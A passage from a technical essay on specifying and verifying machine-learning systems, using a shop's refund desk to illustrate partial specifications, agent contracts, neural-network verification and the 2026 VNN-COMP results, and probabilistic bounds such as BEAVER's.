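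An average score can also hide worse compliance with a particular rule. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, imagines an update that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as not leaking personal data. The update has a better overall score, but the people responsible for the system would reject it.

Kästner is right about the task as a whole, but his advice on vocabulary goes too far for a refund desk. A $200 refund on a $60 order is wrong even if the average result is good. His book also recommends testing individual requirements, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests.

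### Partial specifications

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that a complete specification of a deep-learning model is out of reach and recommends writing down necessary conditions. Seshia and colleagues had already catalogued the kinds that researchers use. Several of them would suit the refund desk:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | If the order total isn't negative, the refund lies between zero and the total |
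| Semantic invariance | Translating the email or changing its greeting leaves the refund the same |
| Monotonicity | A larger claim never gets a smaller refund, all else being equal |
| Fairness | Customers in both language groups are equally likely to get a refund |
| Distributional assumption | New emails come from the same distribution as the training emails |

Testers also use the second and third kinds under the name metamorphic testing, which checks relations between the outputs for related inputs. This works even when nobody knows the right answer. If the Portuguese version of an email gets a $20 refund and the English version gets $60, at least one refund is wrong. With a model that samples, the difference may come from the random draw, so the tester has to run both versions several times and compare the results. Choosing the relations also requires judgement. Changing "Dear Sir"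 to "Hello" shouldn't affect a refund, but it's less clear whether adding "I have shopped here for ten years" should.

A plausible relation can be absurd when it is required for every input. Suppose a network decides whether to pay a claim automatically or send it to staff, and the shop requires that a one-cent change in the claim never change the decision. Claims of $1.00 and $1.01 must then get the same decision, as must claims of $1.01 and $1.02, and so on up to $60, so the network would have to make the same decision for every claim. The 2020 agenda therefore warns against requiring robustness over the whole input domain for networks that choose between categories. Researchers usually require it only near selected inputs, which they call local robustness.

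More generally, a function can satisfy a partial specification and still be useless. A function that refunds nothing satisfies every condition on outputs in the table. It stays within the limits, ignores the greeting, never pays less for a larger claim and treats both language groups alike. Only the examples of refunds that staff actually paid reveal the problem. Partial specifications can exclude particular failures, but the shop still needs a way to measure whether the refunds are right.

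The available languages further limit which properties can be specified. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties of networks, can't express hyperproperties or conditions on several networks, but CAISAR can. One specification in the paper requires two networks to give results within 0.125 of each other for every valid input, which would be useful when a new version replaces an old one.

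Sometimes the larger system has a precise specification although the network has none. Seshia and colleagues use the example of automatic emergency brakes, where a network has to recognise obstacles in camera images. They consider it very hard or impossible to specify that task formally, but the requirement on the car is a single temporal formula:

G(car moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ)

Here Δ is the minimum safe distance. The difficulty is working out from this formula what the network must do. In earlier work, the group derived constraints on the network's inputs from such a formula, but these only indicated where to look for failures and did not specify the network's behaviour.

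### Several acceptable outcomes

A partial refund, a replacement or a question about the damage might all be reasonable responses to the customer with the chipped mug. Song adapts Meyer's contracts to agents by replacing the single correct result with a class of acceptable outcomes. These may include declining to decide because evidence is missing, or passing the case to a person.

Song also changes what counts as evidence. The contract must not let the agent treat a failed lookup as a lookup that found nothing. If the shop's database times out, "no order found" would be a false reason to refuse a refund. The precondition that the lookup succeeded can be tested exactly, unlike resemblance to the training data.

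Song decides whether a run satisfies the contract by combining ordinary assertions with written criteria that a language model applies. The verdict is pass, fail or indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict counts as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules Song leaves it out of the score and reports it separately. Excluding these cases is risky if they are also the hard ones, because the score then covers mainly easy cases.

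A scenario counts as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of k repeated trials. An agent that succeeds in 95% of independent trials passes eight in a row only 66% of the time. Song's method usefully makes the shop write down which outcomes it would accept. It doesn't supply the missing definition, since someone or something still has to decide whether a particular reply belongs to the acceptable class. Song offers illustrations but no controlled experiment.

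### Contracts in existing machine-learning software

Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, studied what goes wrong when programmers use four popular machine-learning libraries: TensorFlow, Scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. They read 1,565 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and extracted 413 contracts from the accepted answers. The most common types were:

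| Contract | Share |
|---|---|
| A condition on a single argument | 28.4% |
| A call that becomes necessary at some point, often after another call | 16.4% |
| A type specific to machine learning, such as an array of 32-bit numbers | 15.2% |
| A call order that always applies | 9.3% |

For instance, a Keras program must call `compile` before it calls `predict`. About 57% of the violations crashed the program, and about 15% produced wrong behaviour without an error.

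Nearly all of this is conventional. Most of the contracts were preconditions on library calls, the kind that Meyer's or Rosenblum's tools could check. They concern how to run a model, and none of them requires its predictions to be right. The selection of posts probably exaggerates this pattern, since people naturally ask for help after a crash but may not notice that anything is wrong when a model is merely mediocre. The researchers also excluded posts whose solution was to tune the model.

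More recently, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also studied the model's replies in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model, to find out which conditions each call needed, including those not stated in the code. One AI agent described what the call had to achieve, and another, which never saw the code, derived the necessary conditions from that description. Two further agents extracted the actual checks from the code and compared them with the list. Three of the researchers reviewed the work.

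At 82% of the calls, the code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of the calls met their whole expected contract. The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions and 72% of the expected postconditions. A condition counts as unmet even if the code enforces it for some values or paths but not others, and these partly enforced conditions make up well over half of the unmet ones. Another analyst might also have derived a somewhat different list of expected conditions.

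Many of the gaps did not come from the difficulty of defining a good answer. STORM, a research assistant program, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to reply "Yes." or "No." followed by a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a reply that starts with "no" in lower case counts as approval. Across 27 of the systems, Weng and colleagues found 268 conditions on the form of a reply, such as the maximum length of a list, that the prompt stated but no code checked.

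The group also showed that 38 underlying faults could cause harm in a running system, and wrote a small patch for each. The patches stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, but 15 faults were only partly fixed, in some cases because a complete fix would have required judging the meaning of a text. Developers evidently leave out many conditions that they could write in a few lines, so the lack of a complete specification explains only some of the missing conditions.

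### The refund desk's requirements

Schuler (2026), in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, separates properties that software can monitor directly, such as timestamps and explicit policy rules, from those that need statistical tests or offline evidence, such as calibration. For the refund desk, it helps to list separately the requirements that a person has to judge:

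| How the shop can check it | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exactly, on each run | The refund is a number between zero and the order total |
| | An approval comes before the payment |
| | Every sum in the summary occurs in the email |
| Only on average | At least 95% of refunds are right |
| | Stated confidence is calibrated |
| | Both language groups get refunds equally often |
| By human judgement | The refund for the chipped mug is fair |
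| | The summary is faithful to the email |

The average requirements also depend partly on human judgement. To check whether 95% of refunds are right, someone has to decide what was right in each sampled case, and two experienced employees may disagree about the mug. Comparing refund rates between language groups doesn't require that decision, but it can't show whether either group got the right refunds.

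The shop can make some requirements easier to check by setting a rule. If it decides that a chipped mug always entitles the customer to half its price, software can check that the amount is exactly right once an employee has recorded the chip. The employee still has to look at the customer's photograph to see whether the mug is chipped, and the rule doesn't cover the other mug, whose colour was not quite as advertised.

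## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is an ordinary function f that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, randomness enters only when software draws a token from the scores that f outputs. One can therefore ask the same question about f as about Hoare's division program. Given a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, does f(x) satisfy Q for every input x that satisfies P?

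for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a verifier tries either to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to show that none exists. It may run out of time before doing either. P and Q are usually linear conditions, such as limits on each input or output value.

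The standard instance is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a chosen input x̂ change the output only slightly:

for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The bars stand for a distance, and ε and δ are small constants. For a network that sorts images into categories, Q usually requires that x get the same category as x̂. A common choice of ε lets every colour value in an image change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the region around it contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. A single proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

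Some properties have a more direct practical meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Under Property 3, one of several written by the system's designers, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. P is then a range for each measurement, and Q is a comparison of scores.

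### Intervals, lines and cases

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. Two such units make a small example, with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 3. Interval arithmetic passes ranges through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit returns at most 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation treats the two sums as independent when both use x₂, which would have to be 1 for the first unit to return 2 and −1 for the second.

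Splitting on whether each unit is on or off removes the problem, because the network is linear in each case:

| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So y ≤ 2, and no smaller bound is possible because y = 2 whenever x₁ = 1.

Linear bound propagation is a compromise between the two methods. It bounds each unit by a straight line in place of a number. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 1. (For a range from l < 0 to u > 0, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) Adding the lines for the two units gives

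y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Because x₂ cancels, this proves y ≤ 3 without splitting into cases. It can't prove y ≤ 2.5, so a verifier would then split on whether one unit is on or off. If the first unit is off, the line for the second gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property in that case. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the second unit, for three cases in total instead of four. This method is called branch and bound, and it can avoid many more cases on larger networks.

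Case splitting also finds errors that sampling misses. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network whose weights look as if training had produced them:

y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the larger of its two inputs. The middle unit is on for all three samples. It is off when x₁ is more than 11.3 times x₂, and the approximation is then much worse. For example, the network returns 10.853 for (10, 0). A verifier used to check whether the error stays below 0.3 for all inputs from 0 to 10 would have to examine this case and would find the counterexample.

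### How hard the problem is

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for each ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units. In practice, many units stay on or stay off for every input that satisfies P, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. The tool ReluSplitter makes harder test problems by rewriting a network so that more units switch between on and off, without changing the function it computes. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

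A feed-forward network passes numbers from layer to layer without loops, so it always finishes. With ReLU units and linear conditions, a verifier can in principle go through all the cases, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle, but the time this takes is. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A claimed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a fast method for finding one whenever it exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

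One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". It translates directly into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of such terms over all clauses, so that y₁ is 1 only if every clause is true. Network inputs can also be fractions, so a second output y₂ sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every x is 0 or 1. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the clauses can all be true together.

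The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any lower bound for network verification that assumed the hypothesis is now unsupported. NP-completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily speed up verifiers, because translating a network into clauses can make the problem much larger.

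Recurrent networks are harder to verify than feedforward ones. They read an input of any length one symbol at a time, updating a stored state after each symbol. With exact numbers, the state can hold unlimited information, enough for the network to simulate any computer program. Bollig's notes therefore treat as undecidable whether such a network accepts any input at all. On a real computer, the network has finitely many states but, as with ordinary programs, too many to enumerate.

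### The 2026 competition

Since 2020 an annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

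| Tool | Solved | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| Agate | 254 (8%) | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Two people at Stony Brook University had AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write Vibecheck over two months, and it still came a close second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack and then a linear bound, with no splitting, and settles almost half of the problems.

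The overall percentages need some care because nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of tiny networks. The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks vary a good deal:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
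| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Checking the ACAS Xu properties once took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Three tools can now prove or disprove all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, which show that the networks break some of the rules engineers wrote for them.

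A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply computed values by one another and use softmax, and both steps are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU is. The 62% is a score on the harder properties, because the benchmark's designers had removed those that a simple method could prove, but they had also simplified the networks to two or three layers. Even VGG16 is small compared with language models. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, has about 1,700 times as many parameters.

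### Progress since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 2,575 problems. Its total later rose to 3,164, mostly because of eight additional benchmarks. On the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track both years, it rose only to 2,615, and 31 of the 40 extra problems were CIFAR-100 images. On the vision transformers, the number of problems solved fell from 125 to 123. Some benchmarks had different problems in the two years, so small changes mean little, but there was no breakthrough on transformers.

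The language for stating properties improved more. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, from 2026, can refer to several networks, or to one network on several inputs, so it can express some hyperproperties. One new benchmark uses it to test whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. Four of the five tools that took part found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A sound verifier never reports that a property has been proved when it is false. The competition can't fully test for this, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. But if every tool misses the counterexample, a tool that wrongly reports the property as proved still earns full points.

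The penalised answers in the table include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed this check, so their number doesn't directly measure unsoundness. Agate's 955 came largely from a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 94 are harder to interpret. Eight were on SoundnessBench, where the designers hide counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, and the other 86 were on the sentence filters.

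The tool ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. On another benchmark, which had eight false properties, ACT found one counterexample and received seven penalties. Its result on the transformers may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence for it.

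Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but when the verifier reports a proof, users mostly have to trust the verifier, which is itself a large program that has not been proved correct. The organisers would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check, as with Rocq.

### What a proof leaves out

A robustness proof covers the region around one input. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no mathematical definition, so people prove robustness around images in a dataset, and a new photograph may lie outside all of those regions. A user could run the verifier again on each new photograph, but this would add some delay.

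Networks with few inputs are an exception. In a benchmark on control systems, the networks have two to six inputs, and P covers the system's whole operating range. Three tools settled all 12 problems, half of them with proofs.

Floating-point arithmetic creates another gap. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network's rounding errors can vary with the machine or the batch. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They counted penalised answers twice, once with exact comparisons and once with a tolerance of one millionth:

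| Tool | Exact | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The competition's rules changed for 2026. A counterexample whose output misses the violation by less than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. In a benchmark of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties and Vibecheck found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property earned points for both a proof and a counterexample, and neither tool was penalised. This is a reasonable way to score a competition, but a car manufacturer would want to know which answer applies to the chip in the car. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, which partly addresses this problem.

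The verified network may also differ from the trained one because most verifiers first convert it to a standard file format, ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, the central operation in many image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

Finally, proving that a network is robust doesn't show that it is accurate. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Its standard-width network for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 classifies 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is both correct and stable for 66.0%. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 steps has a stronger guarantee but classifies only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Similarly, Property 3 is only a partial specification, and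 proving it doesn't show that the pilot gets good advice.

### Why text is harder

A proof about the refund model would have to cover all possible emails, and their number grows exponentially with email length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. If it has tried every email but one and found no violation, it still cannot rule out a violation on the last, because a model that breaks the rule only there would have given the same replies to all the others.

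Like emails, images are too numerous to test one by one, but a verifier can use the network's weights to bound its outputs over a whole region of images at once. This works less well for text because tokens are discrete, and no email lies halfway between "I would like $20 back" and "I would like $200 back". These emails are nearly identical as strings but call for different refunds, so "similar emails get the same refund" would be a bad specification.

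A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one can define a region around that embedding. The bounds computed for that region then tend to grow from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers could double a difference, the guarantee would have to allow for differences growing by a factor of about a billion, even if the real network never came close. One can train a model so that no layer amplifies differences much, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this weakens the sharp attention to particular tokens that makes transformers useful.

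Other methods give weaker guarantees than a proof about all inputs. Some bound the probability of a bad output for a single prompt. Randomised smoothing adds noise to inputs and gives a statistical guarantee.

### Restricting the input

The safeNLP benchmark avoids most of the difficulty by verifying only the small network at the end of the system. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers collected sentences that ask this and made variants of each by adding typing errors, changing words and having a language model paraphrase them. A separate language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, which has 30 entries in the final benchmark. For each original sentence, P is the smallest box that contains all its variants, and Q requires the small network to recognise every point in the box as this question. A second task concerns medical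 questions.

Of the 1,080 properties, 418 hold and 662 fail, but it's hard to know what either figure means for users. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because a box may contain points that correspond to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box and so outside the proof. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the real problem and the network's numbers the embedding gap. The proof also doesn't cover the large model that produces the numbers. Still, a shop could use such a filter to send certain emails straight to staff, and the proof would cover at least the variants someone had thought of.

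Agarwal and colleagues want to restrict the text itself, because they argue that a proof for all inputs is feasible only if a compact rule describes the inputs. One example is a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Complaints of the form "Order [number] arrived [chipped, cracked or late]" would qualify. The model must also take a form that can be combined with such a machine. They propose a weighted automaton, which has finitely many states and a weight on each transition. It scores a string by multiplying the weights along each path for that string and adding the products.

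Their conversion starts from a single attention layer. For the last token, this layer computes a weighted average of vectors vᵢ belonging to the tokens so far:

h = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

Here q depends on the last token and kᵢ on token i. A recurrent network can build up both sums one token at a time and so compute the average exactly. (The printed construction divides by the lower sum twice, but dropping the final division fixes it.) Since q comes from the last token, the network must either be given that token in advance or keep separate sums for every token in the vocabulary.

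To turn the recurrent network into an automaton, the method fills in a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending, each up to a chosen length. Each entry is the network's output for the beginning and ending joined together. If the full table, without the length limit, has finite rank d, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of d of them, an automaton with d states reproduces the network exactly. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation, and a proof about it applies to the network only to the extent that the error is bounded.

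The table has the original problem of size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings of just two tokens, it has 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The construction also covers only one attention layer, while a language model has dozens, with other operations between them. For now it is a theoretical link between two kinds of model and can't be used to verify a refund desk.

A shop could restrict its input far more simply by replacing the email with a form. If the form lists 20 products, five kinds of damage and four possible requests, there are 400 possible complaints. The shop could run a seeded model on all of them and have an employee check each refund. But it could then store the 400 approved answers in a table and stop using the model, which it wanted for customers who write in their own words.

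## Specifications that state a probability

If customers write in their own words and a language model processes their messages, the shop can't guarantee the right refund on every run, but it can require the right refund with a stated probability. If the shop knows the probability of each random choice in the program, it can prove that the program meets this requirement in much the same way as Hoare and Dijkstra proved programs correct.

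### From conditions to expected values

Dijkstra's weakest precondition wp(Q, R) is either true or false in a given starting state. In the early 1980s Dexter Kozen replaced these truth values with numbers, and Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later developed the idea into a calculus for programs that make random choices. An expression E, with a non-negative value in every final state, replaces the postcondition R. wp(Q, E) is then the average value of E when Q finishes, counting runs that never finish as zero.

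To use a condition R in this calculus, one writes [R] for the number that is 1 if R is true and 0 if it is false. The average of [R] is the probability that Q finishes with R true. Dijkstra's rules for assignments and consecutive statements still apply, with E in place of R, so wp(x := f, E) is E with f in place of every x. The rule for `if` now adds numbers, and random choice needs a new rule:

- wp(if B then Q₁ else Q₂, E) = [B] × wp(Q₁, E) + [¬B] × wp(Q₂, E)
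- wp(Q₁ ⊕ₚ Q₂, E) = p × wp(Q₁, E) + (1 − p) × wp(Q₂, E)

Q₁ ⊕ₚ Q₂ runs Q₁ with probability p and Q₂ otherwise, so its result is a weighted average.

Suppose a customer with a $60 order should get $20 back, and the model returns $20 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The same rule answers several questions:

| E | wp | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| [amount = 20] | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | Probability of the right refund |
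| amount | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 | Average refund in dollars |
| [amount ≤ 60] | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | Probability that the refund is within the total |

### Retrying a call

A common way to make an unreliable call more reliable is to repeat it until it succeeds, up to k times:

```
ok := false;  n := 0;
while not ok and n < k do
    n := n + 1;
    ok := true with probability p, otherwise ok := false
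```

Let sᵢ be the probability of eventual success when i attempts remain and none has succeeded yet. With no attempts left, s₀ = 0. Otherwise the rule for random choice gives

sᵢ = p × 1 + (1 − p) × sᵢ₋₁

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − sᵢ = (1 − p)(1 − sᵢ₋₁), so each extra attempt multiplies the probability of failure by 1 − p. The whole loop therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

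For p = 0.9 this is 0.9 with one attempt, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three.

The counterpart of Hoare's loop invariant here is an expression whose average value stays the same through each pass. For this loop, the expression is 1 if `ok` is true and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁿ if `ok` is false.

Without the limit k, the loop could run forever, because every attempt might fail. No quantity is certain to decrease on each pass, so the usual argument for total correctness doesn't work. But if p is above zero, the probability of more than k passes, (1 − p)ᵏ, shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the loop finishes with probability 1.

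The derivation has two premises: the shop knows p, and the attempts are independent. The second is easy to overlook because the program simply uses the same p on every pass. Suppose the model always handles nine emails in ten correctly and always misreads the tenth. Its average success rate is 0.9, and after three attempts it is still 0.9. The calculus gives this answer too, provided that the program first draws the kind of email and then runs the loop. (The program also assumes that `ok` is always accurate.)

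### Probabilistic model checking

For systems with finitely many states, software can do these calculations automatically. The system takes the form of a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM then evaluates formulas like this one:

P≥0.97 [ F answered ]

It reads "with probability at least 0.97, the customer eventually gets an answer", where F is the operator from linear temporal logic.

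Suppose each call to the model produces a usable answer with probability 0.9 and an unusable one with probability 0.08, in which case the software tries again. With probability 0.02 the connection fails and the software gives up. If x is the probability that the customer eventually gets an answer, then

x = 0.9 + 0.08x

so x = 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. The formula is true, but it would be false with 0.99 in place of 0.97. For a larger chain, the checker solves a system of such equations, with one unknown for each state.

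Ordinary model checking requires only the possible transitions. Probabilistic model checking also requires their probabilities, and its answer is only as accurate as the values someone entered, here 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. A language model computes its own transition probabilities, one token at a time. But the next token depends on all the text so far, so an exact Markov chain would need a separate state for every possible text.

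### Bounding the probability for one prompt

Most of those texts are extremely unlikely, so a tool may be able to learn a good deal without examining them. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, December 2025) uses this idea to bound the probability that a language model's reply to one prompt satisfies a constraint. It builds a tree of partial replies, starting from the empty reply. One forward pass (a single run of the network) gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the partial reply at its end.

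At each step, BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished reply. It discards an unfinished reply as soon as that reply violates the constraint. This is valid only if no continuation could repair the violation, as is the case with violations of safety properties.

At every stage, the total probability of 1 has three parts: finished replies that satisfy the constraint, replies that violate it, and branches not yet explored. The probability of satisfying the constraint lies between the first part, if all the unexplored branches violate it, and the sum of the first and third parts, if they all satisfy it.

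In the paper's toy example, a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens has to write a command that lists the files in a directory. The constraint forbids deleting files, changing permissions and touching the password file. The bounds develop like this:

| Forward passes | Satisfied | Violated | Unexplored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
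| 2 | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.775 | 0.045 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.185 | 0.602 | 0.213 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

After ten forward passes, the probability that the model produces a safe command is certain to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. For comparison, Suresh and colleagues also sample complete replies at random and add up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Ten such replies took 34 forward passes, but only four were distinct, and the bounds on the probability were 0.448 and 0.93.

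The group then tested four real models on 100 mathematical word problems with letters in place of numbers. The answer to each is a formula, and the solver Z3 checks whether it always equals the reference formula. Both methods had up to 100 forward passes per problem and stopped early once the bounds were within 0.01 of each other. The table shows averages over the 100 problems:

| Model | BEAVER's bounds | Passes | Sampling bounds | Passes |
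|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.343 to 0.356 | 25 | 0.341 to 0.433 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.395 to 0.439 | 52 | 0.356 to 0.704 | 85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.404 to 0.426 | 39 | 0.384 to 0.541 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.435 to 0.454 | 33 | 0.430 to 0.552 | 60 |

Generating a reply takes one forward pass per token, and the reference formulas average 12 tokens, so the 25 passes needed here take only about as much compute as two ordinary answers. Suresh and colleagues rank the models by their lower bounds, but the range for Qwen2.5-14B overlaps with those of both larger models, so the bounds don't show whether it ranks above or below them.

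In a second test, prompts asked for the email addresses of 100 real people. For each of the four models, BEAVER proved on 66 to 69 of the prompts that the model would reveal a known leaked address with a probability above 10%. The sampling method proved this on only 15 to 20. Both methods give bounds that hold with certainty. Statistical estimates are more common and can cover many prompts at once, but they carry a small risk of error.

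BEAVER works best on short replies, and the tests allowed at most 32 tokens. If the most likely token always has probability 0.9, the most likely reply of 12 tokens has probability 0.28, but one of 100 tokens has probability 0.00003, so the tool would have to explore an enormous number of branches. Small branches can also add up. In another toy run, each branch still unexplored after eight passes had a probability of at most 0.08, but their total probability was 0.33.

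The tool also needs the probability of every token at each step, which a shop that uses a model through an API usually can't get. The bounds hold only for the temperature and other settings used in the calculation.

A program must be able to decide exactly whether the constraint holds. When Suresh and colleagues tested whether models write secure code, their constraint was that a detector finds no known insecure pattern. The resulting bounds apply to the detector's output, and code that passes may still be insecure.

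The greatest limitation for the refund desk is that each calculation covers a single prompt. Suppose an employee has read an email and decided that $20 is the right refund, and BEAVER calculates that the model returns $20 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. If the shop repeats the same prompt with fresh random draws, the attempts are independent, so the probability that at least one of three is right is between 0.973 and 0.992. Both premises of the retry formula hold, but only for an email whose correct refund the shop already knows.

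### Contracts that carry a probability

A contract for an agent has to cover a whole session, with many replies and tool calls. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Meyer's contracts to agents by adding three numbers, p, δ and k. It omits some formulas because of a patent claim that has since been withdrawn. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the full definition.

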